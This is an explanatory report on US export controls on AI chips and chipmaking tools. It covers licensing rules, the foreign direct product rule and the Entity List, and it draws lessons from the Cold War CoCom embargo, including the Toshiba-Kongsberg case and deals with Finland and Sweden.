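# Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools: how they are enforced and what they cost third countries

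## AI chips, the machines that make them, and how export controls work

Export controls on AI chips are laws that bar companies from sending certain chips, or the machines that make them, to particular countries or buyers, or for particular uses, without a government licence. The most far-reaching are American and target China. They took their present shape in October 2022. The Reuters article *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* called this the biggest shift in decades in US policy on exporting technology to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers goods with both civilian and military uses.

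The United States cannot run these controls alone. Firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make much of what the rules cover, and finished chips pass through resellers and data centres in many other places. Whether a control works therefore depends heavily on third countries, meaning those that neither impose it nor are its target. Some are middle powers, states such as the Netherlands, South Korea, Malaysia or Brazil that have economic or technical weight but cannot set the rules alone.

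### What an AI chip does

A large AI model is a long list of numbers called weights. The biggest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion. To produce one word of an answer, a computer multiplies its input by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Each multiplication is simple, and most don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time. An ordinary processor has at most a few hundred versatile cores, while an AI chip has thousands of small, less versatile arithmetic units that all perform the same operation at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type first developed for video games.

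A chip's arithmetic units sit idle unless data reaches them quickly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers HBM critical both to training a model and to running a finished one (inference), according to its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024).

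Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips because the computer must work through trillions of words, adjusting the model's weights after each batch. Meta reported that training its 405-billion-weight model took about 31 million hours of work on the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip. A single H100 would have needed some 3,500 years. At 16,000 chips, the most Meta used, the same work takes under three months. Running the trained model takes fewer chips, but each copy still needs at least eleven H100s unless engineers compress it, because the weights fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and an H100 holds 80. A service with millions of users runs many copies at once.

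The number of chips matters as much as their quality, and analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply it. Export controls can therefore be effective even when some chips are smuggled. A few dozen smuggled chips can help a university laboratory but are nearly useless to a company that wants to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

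### Who makes the chips

Two Californian companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the AI chips available to most buyers. Google and Amazon design their own, largely for their own data centres. According to figures in the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, Nvidia's chips supplied 67 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, Google's 18 percent and Amazon's 11 percent. Chips from all other designers, including the Chinese company Huawei, made up the remaining 4 percent or so. These figures do not show where the chips are or who uses them.

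Nvidia and AMD own no factories for these chips, so they send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI processors, most of them in Taiwan. Three firms make almost all the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

All of these factories depend on a small group of toolmakers. The hardest step is lithography, which prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines do this for most chips. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a shorter wavelength. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. Other tools deposit thin layers of material on the wafer, etch them away, clean the surface and inspect the result. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading makers of these tools. According to the American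 Action Forum, the United States accounts for 41 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each.

At the end of the supply chain, companies such as Super Micro in California and Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron in Taiwan build the processors into servers, often eight to a machine, and sell the servers to cloud companies, data centres and resellers.

A government can block only goods that pass through its territory or through firms subject to its laws. Dozens of governments would have to act together to cut a country off from cars or ordinary steel. The Dutch government alone can cut off a country's supply of EUV machines, and either the US or Taiwanese government could largely cut off its supply of the best AI processors. The American Action Forum says China is strong in the other things AI needs, including data, skilled people and manufacturing capacity.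 Computing power is one of the few inputs that are both scarce and possible to control.

This leverage has limits. It is greatest at the top of the supply chain, where there are one to five suppliers, and weakest at the bottom, where servers go to many buyers and officials have no good way to track them. China also has chokepoints of its own. When BIS tightened its rules in December 2024, Beijing responded by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *BIS Further Targets China’s Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, point out that each new layer of conditions gives China more reason to build its own supply, and so may shorten the time that China remains dependent on the supply the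 controls restrict.

### Four questions and a licence

Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. Any one of these factors can be enough to require a licence.

How an export is controlled depends first on the item. BIS's Commerce Control List describes goods, software and know-how in technical terms. An AI chip falls under the strictest entries if its computing power exceeds certain limits, whatever its brand name or intended market.

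US export controls sort destinations into country groups. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The license requirement for advanced AI chips also covers many countries outside that group. Until November 2026 it covered about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS added them because of diversion, which is when a lawfully sold item is moved to a forbidden user or destination.

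The main tool for restricting particular users is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive specified items without a licence. A listed organisation can easily avoid the restriction by using a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to any company in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, but it suspended the change less than two months later during trade talks with China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). AI chips are also subject to a broader rule, which requires a licence if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China, wherever in the world it takes delivery.

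Use is the hardest to verify because it happens after the sale. The October 2022 rules required licences for goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer or for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. In November 2026 BIS extended this approach to any data centre, in any country, that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. In practice, sellers have to investigate their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the test depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale, and it applies again if a data centre later changes its customers.

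The rules also apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Sending a controlled server from Singapore to Shanghai is a reexport, and passing it from one company to another inside Singapore is a transfer. Both can require American permission.

A licence permits a stated transaction, usually with conditions. How BIS reviews applications matters at least as much as whether it requires them. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review it decides without presuming denial. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year because it reasoned that firms are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

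The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out that change, which shows how the four questions combine. It concerns the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line. If Nvidia applies to ship an H200 from the United States to a civilian customer in Shanghai and supplies the required certifications, BIS reviews the application case by case. The presumption of denial applies if the same chip goes to that customer's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, or if a reseller in a third country sends it on to Shanghai. A sale for a forbidden military use fails the certification. After delivery, BIS may ask for an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that the item is where the buyer declared and is being used as declared, but it needs the host government's cooperation.

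### One country's control or many

Unilateral controls come from a single country. Plurilateral controls come from a small group of governments that agree on particular goods, as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have partly done on chipmaking tools. Multilateral controls come from a standing body with wide membership. The main one for dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, successor to the Cold War committee CoCom. It has 42 members, including Russia, and decides by consensus, so any member can block a new control.

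A unilateral control works less well when foreign firms sell a comparable product. Suppose Washington forbids Lam Research to sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory, and a Japanese firm offers one about as good. The factory loses a few months, and Lam loses the sale to its rival. The rival can spend the revenue on its next generation of machines, so the next American ban has less force. According to the American Action Forum, US controls have historically been stricter than European and Asian ones, and foreign companies have filled the gap. BIS's rules on chipmaking and supercomputing make some allowance for this by providing for case-by-case review where an unrestricted foreign product performs the same function as the American one.

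A unilateral control can still work if nobody else sells a close substitute, or if switching to one delays the buyer by years. Otherwise, Washington can persuade other governments to adopt the same control, or it can claim authority over foreign products made with American technology, as the foreign direct product rule is meant to do. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, combines the two approaches. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that US officials would negotiate with allies for a set period and then impose the controls on foreign firms directly.

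### What the controls are for

US officials have given several reasons for the controls, and the same policy can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

The main reason for the October 2022 controls was to deny military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) linked advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, autonomous military systems, faster military planning, surveillance and human rights abuses. The bureau restricted all of China, although this aim, taken narrowly, would require only a ban on military and security buyers. Officials have justified the breadth by pointing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces. Success is difficult to measure because outsiders seldom see which chips an army has, and many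 military applications probably need far fewer chips than a frontier model does.

Slowing frontier AI in China is a wider aim. When BIS tightened the rules in December 2024, it said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry. The justification was still military, but the controls now targeted a whole field of technology. The natural way to measure the slowdown is by how long the best Chinese models take to match the best American ones. The two objectives can also conflict, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei.

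For years, American policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead in computing. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped that approach for advanced chips and called for "as large of a lead as possible". BIS repeated the phrase at a briefing on the October 2022 rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). The January 2026 rule has a weaker aim. Its conditions are meant to ensure that the destination country's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States, which could be true even if the American lead shrank every year. They also cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States.

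The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the aim of denying computing power to adversaries and added a commercial one. According to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the government would promote complete packages of American AI technology to allies, largely to keep them from becoming dependent on China, while pressing them to align their export controls with its own. Tang and Tran found that in early 2026 officials had not settled whether the overall goal was to cap China's capability, slow its growth, or only shape the conditions under which it grows.

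### Main events, 2019 to 2026

Reuters and Miller & Chevalier trace most of this sequence up to mid-2026; Morrison Foerster and Eastland cover its last two entries.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Under US pressure, the Dutch government lets ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China lapse |
| May 2020 | The United States extends its foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei |
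| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking tools |
| July to September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, begins to require licences for more advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM, 24 types of tool and 140 organisations; China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
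| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it declines to enforce from May |
| September 2025 | BIS extends the Entity List to majority-owned and half-owned affiliates, then suspends the change |
| January 2026 | BIS opens sales of the H200 to China to case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, and for five more countries |
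| December 2026 | Congressional leaders clear the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which has yet to pass |

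## The Cold War precedent: CoCom and the countries outside it

From about 1950 to 1994, the United States organised a shared technology embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members restricted sales to the Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies and China. CoCom provides a much longer record than the present controls do of how allies, neutral countries and targeted countries behave.

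### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members were the United States, Japan and most of NATO. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, bringing the total to seventeen. No treaty bound them. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom remained an informal "gentlemen's agreement" because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met in Paris, where the secretariat was still short of staff, space and equipment in 1983.

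The delegates negotiated common lists of banned goods. The most contentious, the International List, covered civilian goods with military uses, such as computers, machine tools and telephone exchanges. Each government applied the list through its own laws, licensing offices and customs service; CoCom itself issued no licences and imposed no penalties.

An Italian firm that wanted to sell a listed computer to a Soviet hospital had to apply to the Italian government, which could approve the least sensitive items on its own. For anything else, if the government favoured the sale, it had to ask CoCom for an exception, which any other member could block. Members also had to agree unanimously to add an item to the list or remove one.

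CoCom granted thousands of exceptions each year during the détente of the 1970s. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting them for exports to the Soviet Union. The United States had requested most of the exceptions, and its allies suspected it of trying to reach the market first.

Members also disagreed about which exports were dangerous. In 1950 British officials saw little objection to selling Eastern Europe 500 grams of thorium nitrate for chemical analysis, while the Americans opposed selling even the smallest quantity, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British archives. Britain needed Soviet timber to build houses and wanted to pay for it with machinery.

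China at first faced a longer list of restricted goods than the Soviet Union because it had fought in the Korean War. By 1985 it faced looser controls than the Soviet Union, and CoCom members had agreed to speed up exceptions for China because they wanted to help it modernise.

### What was wrong with it in 1987

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, sent a panel to Europe and Asia in 1986 to find out how well the system worked. In *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), the panel judged CoCom reasonably effective and much better than a few years earlier, but found serious faults.

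The list was too long to police. Members had limited staff, and time spent on ordinary personal computers left less for advanced machine tools. In every Asian country they visited, panel members saw microelectronics or computers on open sale that matched the lower end of the list. The list was hard to shorten because one member's objection could keep an item on it, and governments that no longer believed in the control then enforced it half-heartedly. The panel wanted to allow removals without unanimous agreement. British officials disagreed, telling a later panel in 1990 that only consensus kept competition between members fair, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* (1991).

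Licensing was uneven too. When a product's status was unclear, American firms tended to refuse the order or ask for permission, while foreign firms were more likely to ship. Japan's trade ministry handled about 400,000 licence applications a year. An office of 11 people reviewed the 1 percent or so that were for Communist countries, according to the National Academies' *Panel Foreign Fact-Finding Mission Reports* of 1987. The ministry made no checks after delivery.

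The panel called sales through third countries the weakest link. A CoCom government could ask for an import certificate, in which the buyer's government pledged that the goods would not go on to a banned destination. But members requested these from only a handful of countries outside CoCom. Singapore claimed to have a certificate system, but the panel concluded that it was largely mythical. About 400 ships a month passed through the port, a tenth of them from the Soviet bloc, and the US customs attaché responsible for Singapore was stationed in Bangkok.

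One smuggling case combined these gaps. A West German trader allegedly used front companies in South Africa and West Germany to buy seven American VAX computers, which were useful for designing microchips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment in 1983, but some of the equipment reached the Soviet Union. The trader was still wanted in West Germany and the United States in 1987.

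The United States tried to close such gaps by requiring its own permission for reexports of American goods, even from one ally to another. No other CoCom member did this. The panel thought the policy was self-defeating. Foreign firms often ignored the requirement, especially when a product contained few American parts, and allied governments took it as a sign of distrust. The panel also reasoned that officials in Washington were unlikely to stop a sale that the government of the reexporting country could not.

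### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most notorious breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for cutting ship propellers. A propeller blade has a complex curved surface, and a badly shaped blade makes noise that an enemy can hear. To cut a blade accurately, a machine must control movement along several axes at once. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, made a model that controlled nine. CoCom barred the sale of this model to the Soviet bloc.

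Toshiba Machine had refused earlier Soviet requests, but Lind and Mastanduno write that it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government later defended those sales partly by arguing that CoCom "did not work very well".

Between late 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine supplied eight machines to a Soviet state importer through a trading company. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. The trading company applied for a Japanese export licence as though it were selling a simpler lathe and attached a signed contract as proof, and the Japanese ministry accepted the papers. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, an article by Galeev and Sastry for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that Norway's trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept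 adjusting the software at the Soviet site until 1984.

Routine enforcement did not detect the sale. When the National Academies' panel visited Japan in early 1986, it found no evidence that the country had ever shipped banned technology directly to the Soviet bloc. By then the machines had been in a Leningrad shipyard for more than a year. An employee of the trading company exposed the deal, and by the end of 1986 the US government knew of it.

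In March 1987 the US government asked Japan and Norway to investigate. Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in May. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen and gave the two men suspended prison sentences. The chairman and the president of the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, resigned.

Members of Congress wanted much more, and some smashed Toshiba products with hammers in front of cameras. After a very large lobbying campaign by Toshiba, Congress passed a trade law in 1988 that, for three years, barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and stopped the US government from buying from their parent companies. This was narrower than the full ban on Toshiba imports that Galeev and Sastry describe. They attribute the severity of the American response partly to fear of Japanese competition. Other diversions that helped Soviet weapons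 designers, including the VAX case, had drawn no comparable response.

Estimates of the damage varied. The Pentagon concluded that the machines had helped Soviet submarines become quieter rapidly. One congressman said they had halved the range at which American submarines could detect Soviet ones, and that the United States would need 30 new submarines at a cost of $30 billion. The timing weakens the larger claims, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter in the late 1970s, before the first Toshiba machine arrived, and the French machines also came earlier. Pumps, gears and turbines also make noise, which a better propeller doesn't reduce. The machines probably helped, but no public evidence separates their effect from that of the wider Soviet effort.

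### Pressing the countries outside

CoCom's rules did not bind neutral countries, some of which made goods that the Soviet Union badly wanted. One was Sweden, whose leading manufacturer of ball bearings, SKF, sold to the Eastern bloc. Bearings go into almost every engine and vehicle, including tanks and aircraft. From 1950 American officials pressed both SKF and the Swedish government to follow the embargo, and the company and the government quarrelled over which of them was responsible for complying.

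Sweden reached a settlement with Washington in June 1951, known as the Stockholm agreement. It followed the embargo without joining CoCom, and the United States tolerated a small continuing trade in bearings. Sweden gave up strategic sales in the East but kept its formal neutrality and its good standing with Western suppliers. The Soviet Union, East Germany and Poland accounted for 7.5 percent of Swedish trade in 1950 and 4.9 percent in 1953. Over the same period, Western Europe's share of Swedish exports grew from 62 to 66 percent, so the cost was bearable, though the embargo was not the only cause of the shift.

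American pressure on the neutrals rose again in the 1980s. In January 1985 President Reagan ordered the Pentagon to review sales of commercial technology to a group of countries that included Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland. Under Section 5(k) of the US export law, a country that adopted controls comparable to CoCom's would get the same treatment as a member. Its companies could buy less sensitive items under a general licence, with no application for each shipment, and other licences would be issued automatically after 15 or 30 days. People in the trade called this "Gold Card" status.

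American officials warned Austria in 1984 that it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery", according to *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019). At the end of that year, Austria adopted a policy of applying the country of origin's restrictions to each shipment. It gave up some of its freedom as a trading crossroads but kept its access to American technology. Because it had not adopted CoCom's list, it could still call the policy its own. Enforcement was weaker than the law suggested, because customs officers disliked opening goods in transit and had too few staff to search without a tip-off.

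The hardest bargaining was with Finland, which shared a long border with the Soviet Union and in 1981 was its fifth-largest supplier of high technology. In May 1985 the Finnish company Rauma-Repola contracted to build two research submersibles for the Soviet Academy of Sciences that could dive to six kilometres. The company had kept the CIA informed, and the CIA had raised no objection. The Americans seem to have doubted that the design would work. In February 1986, after realising that it might work, they asked the company to cancel the contract. They argued that such craft could cut undersea cables and remove the devices that tracked Soviet submarines.

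The company refused, and President Mauno Koivisto said he had no power to stop a private firm from selling Finnish technology. Washington then froze export licences for Finland. Under a settlement reached in June 1987, Rauma-Repola would deliver the two craft late and with reduced performance, and would accept no further orders. Finland would tighten its controls on Western goods, and the Confederation of Finnish Industries would screen applications and warn the US embassy of sensitive exports, including Finnish-made ones. In return, Finland became the second country, after Switzerland, to receive 5(k) status. Officials recorded the agreement in an exchange of letters because a formal treaty would have contradicted Finnish neutrality.

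Finland lost a promising line of business but gained much easier access to American technology. The informality of the arrangement later limited enforcement. In 1991 the Finnish Supreme Court cleared two businessmen of treason for selling Western computer equipment to the Soviet Union, because Finland had never committed itself to CoCom's rules. The men paid fines for breaking Finnish export regulations.

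In secret talks, American officials repeatedly told the Finns that little Western technology was leaking through Finland, but they pressed the Finns anyway. Jensen-Eriksen thinks the Americans feared that allies would stop complying if the Soviets could buy from neutrals, and hoped that one neutral's acceptance would push the others to follow. Sweden felt this pressure. Its defence procurement agency had inspected the premises of firms that imported sensitive American computers since 1982, yet in 1988 Sweden still lacked the status that Finland and Switzerland enjoyed, and complained.

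Finland gave way because it needed Western components more than extra Soviet orders, and because its business leaders already wanted closer ties with Western Europe. Singapore had less reason to agree. Washington asked it to sign a broad agreement on controls, but a Singapore newspaper objected that the draft offered no better licensing terms in return and demanded more than India had accepted. Singapore was still resisting when the panel visited. The National Academies concluded that many governments would not cooperate without inducements. Both cases fit that view, although Singapore, as a small trading port, also had much more transit business to lose than Finland.

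### Did the embargo work?

The best evidence of what got past the controls came from a KGB officer code-named Farewell. In 1981 he gave French intelligence the Soviet Union's own records of its efforts to acquire Western technology. According to these records, Soviet agencies met more than 3,500 requests for equipment and documents between 1976 and 1980, about half of those Soviet industry had made. According to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, about 70 percent of the items obtained were under Western export controls. The share was much the same from 1981 to 1985, when the controls were tighter.

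The panel warned that the officials who compiled these records had reason to exaggerate their success. Soviet agencies went after things that the Soviet Union could not buy openly, so the 70 percent share of controlled goods does not prove that the embargo was useless. The figure also leaves out what the Soviets would have bought, and how much, if they had been free to. Much of the most valuable material came from espionage, which export licensing cannot prevent.

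Estimates of the Soviet lag in electronics differ. Lind and Mastanduno cite Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export control work and said in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of 2 to 5 years. They also cite a later Pentagon calculation from the Farewell papers, which found that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon was campaigning for tighter controls when it produced the second. The National Academies' panel estimated that the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technology and did not think it was catching up.

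Even an exact figure for the lag would not show how much of it the embargo caused, because problems within the Soviet system also contributed. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing a new process could make them miss those quotas. Ministries competed for the same smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Copying didn't help much either, because by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western chip plant, Western firms had moved on to newer technology.

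The Soviet chemical industry offers a rough comparison, because Western firms sold it plant and equipment. Its factories also remained dependent on foreign suppliers. One group of managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. If Soviet industry struggled to absorb technology it could buy, it would probably have lagged in electronics even without an embargo, though the controls may have widened the gap.

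The type of equipment the Soviets acquired mattered as much as the quantity. The National Academies' panel thought that a few diverted units of most products had little military value, because copying them required a whole manufacturing base. Machines used to make other products were the exception. In the 1970s the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets precision grinders for ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. A similar distinction applies today between AI chips and lithography machines, because a single advanced machine can print chips for years.

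Lind and Mastanduno conclude from this history that control lists grow, enforcement weakens as they do, and allies start to defect. Their strongest example of defection is the Siberian gas pipeline. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying the project, and European governments told their firms to ignore the order. Galeev and Sastry write of CoCom that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", though they also call enforcement its great weakness and describe its results as mixed.

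The two verdicts differ less than they first appear to. CoCom did not prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military rival, and Lind and Mastanduno consider it a failure if that was its goal. They accept that the controls plausibly helped to preserve a Western lead, which is the more modest result that Galeev and Sastry seem to mean by success. The size of that effect cannot be determined from either article.

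CoCom's members made large cuts to the control list in 1954, in 1958 and during the 1960s, so the claim that lists always grow is too strong. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its aims were narrow. Enforcement slackened during détente and recovered in the 1980s. The list seems to have followed the members' fear of the Soviet Union, growing after war broke out in Korea and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and shrinking in between. A control is still hard to keep narrow during a long rivalry, because governments add to the list in crises.

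### Why China is a harder target

Trade with the whole Soviet bloc made up at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade. The Soviet Union bought Western goods but sold few advanced products the West depended on. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and many technology companies could not replace it with another market. It can also retaliate, as it has with its mineral exports.

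CoCom's members also shared a fear of the Soviet Union. Most belonged to military alliances formed against it, and crises over Berlin and Cuba reminded them of the danger. Today's suppliers don't agree on how much of a threat China is. Washington sees it as its main rival, the Netherlands faces no direct military threat from it, and South Korea worries about being drawn into a war between the United States and China.

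Chinese companies are better than Soviet factories were at using the technology they obtain. They compete in world markets, and they recruit engineers from firms such as ASML and TSMC, as Soviet enterprises rarely could. They therefore mostly lack the failings that helped CoCom so much by limiting what Soviet factories could do with Western technology.

CoCom also had the advantage that its decisions applied to every member at once. The present controls come from separate negotiations. The Dutch and Japanese rules followed months after the American ones, and Chinese firms used the interval to stockpile machines. But the National Academies' panel thought that CoCom could control only goods that few friendly countries outside it could make, and the most advanced chips and lithography machines meet that condition far more easily than the personal computers of the 1980s did.

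The two articles recommend different responses. Galeev and Sastry want stronger multilateral institutions and better ways to track chips. Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom, because a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose publicly between Washington and Beijing, and some might refuse to join. Finland's quiet exchange of letters gives their view some support, since it secured cooperation that a treaty would have ruled out. But that deal was with one small country, and Washington would now need many such deals, which would bring gaps and delays.

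### What replaced CoCom

By 1990 European governments no longer expected a Soviet invasion, and many wanted to sell telephone equipment to the East. The United States proposed replacing CoCom's long list with a short core of advanced items. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Two years later its former members formed the Wassenaar Arrangement with Russia and several other former Soviet-bloc states.

The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps a common list of arms and dual-use goods, but it names no target country, and China is not a member. Updates to the list require consensus, and Russia has used this rule to obstruct them as its relations with the West have worsened.

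The larger change is that one government can no longer block another's sales, as it could under CoCom when a member asked to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union. Under Wassenaar, each member decides for itself whether to license an export, and members mainly exchange information about what they have sold. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are on the Wassenaar list, but the arrangement does not oblige the Netherlands to keep them from China.

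## How American law reaches foreign goods and firms

Since the Wassenaar Arrangement gives no government a veto over another's exports, the United States relies largely on its own law to stop foreign companies from selling to China. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over any item "subject to the EAR", wherever it is and whoever owns it. Many sales of such items still need no licence.

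### American goods abroad

The simplest test is origin. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover all US-origin items wherever they are, as well as everything in the United States, including goods passing through from one foreign country to another. An etching machine made in California is still subject to the EAR after a Korean factory has bought it, used it for ten years and put it up for sale, and the rules apply to whoever holds it. Shipping it through Singapore makes no difference, because the law treats goods in transit as going to their final destination.

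CoCom's members resented this claim in the 1980s, but it does not cover many of today's leading AI processors. TSMC makes most leading AI processors in Taiwan, so they are not of US origin, and many never enter the United States.

### Counting the American parts

A foreign-made product can become subject to the EAR because of the American parts inside it. Under the de minimis test, a product going to most destinations, including China, is subject if controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value. For a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, the threshold is 10 percent.

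Suppose a Korean company sells a machine to a Chinese buyer for $10 million. It contains $4 million of American parts, but only the $2.4 million of parts that would need a licence if shipped to China separately count towards the threshold. The share is therefore 24 percent, and the machine is outside the EAR. Another $200,000 of controlled parts would raise the share to 26 percent, and the company would have to check whether the sale needs a licence. That machine might still fall below the threshold if sold to a buyer in Germany, because fewer of its parts need a licence to go there. The manufacturer calculates the share itself, using market prices, and must keep a record of the calculation.

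The test does not count American technology used to design or make a physical product. A processor designed entirely in California and made in Taiwan may therefore have no American content.

### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule covers goods based on how they are made. A product can qualify if its maker used specified American technology or software directly, or if it comes from a factory where even one essential piece of equipment, such as a testing machine, is itself the product of such technology. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA supply advanced chip factories around the world, so practically every advanced chip meets the second condition.

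Under each version of the rule, whether a foreign good is covered depends on how it was made and on its buyer, destination or use. The original version covered only goods already under national security controls and bound for certain countries. Huawei, which BIS had put on the Entity List in 2019, could therefore still have TSMC make chips that Huawei had designed. In May 2020 BIS extended the rule to those chips. In August it broadened the rule again, adding the licence requirement that now appears in another part of the EAR, according to BIS's *Foreign Direct Products Rules*. BIS later used the same method against other targets.

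| Version | Year | Foreign-made goods covered | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 2020 | Any that meet the production test | A listed Huawei company is a party to the sale, or the goods go into its products |
| Other listed computing organisations | 2022 | Any that meet the production test | The same conditions, for these organisations |
| Supercomputers | 2022 | Any that meet the production test | The goods are for a supercomputer in China |
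| Advanced chips | 2022 | Chips above the US performance limits and computers that contain them | At first for China, now for any destination |
| Chipmaking tools | 2024 | The most advanced tools | The tools are going to China, Macau or another country in Group D:5 |
| Advanced chip factories | 2024 | A wider range of tools | The recipient is a specially marked organisation on the Entity List or, in the current text, any factory in China that makes advanced logic or memory chips |

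BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the advanced-chip version in December 2024, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In November 2026 it kept that version's worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster note, but scrapped another version, which it had never enforced, for AI model weights.

The tool versions reach furthest, because they cover a foreign-made tool if it contains even one chip from a factory that uses American-derived equipment, as nearly every modern machine does. BIS also abolished the de minimis threshold for these tools when they contain a controlled chip of US origin. On paper, the United States claimed authority over almost any advanced chipmaking tool a foreign company might sell to China.

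BIS then gave much of this up by exempting shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list when the rule came out, so tools shipped from factories there needed American permission. The exemption left Japan and the Netherlands to control their own toolmakers. The Match Act would put a time limit on that arrangement.

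All the versions in the table depend on what the seller knows. Under US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS can also notify a company directly that particular foreign goods are subject to the EAR.

### The Entity List

An Entity List entry names an organisation and states which items need a licence and how BIS will review applications. For many Chinese technology companies, the requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that could otherwise go to China without a licence. Exporters can always apply, but BIS usually reviews applications under a presumption of denial (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

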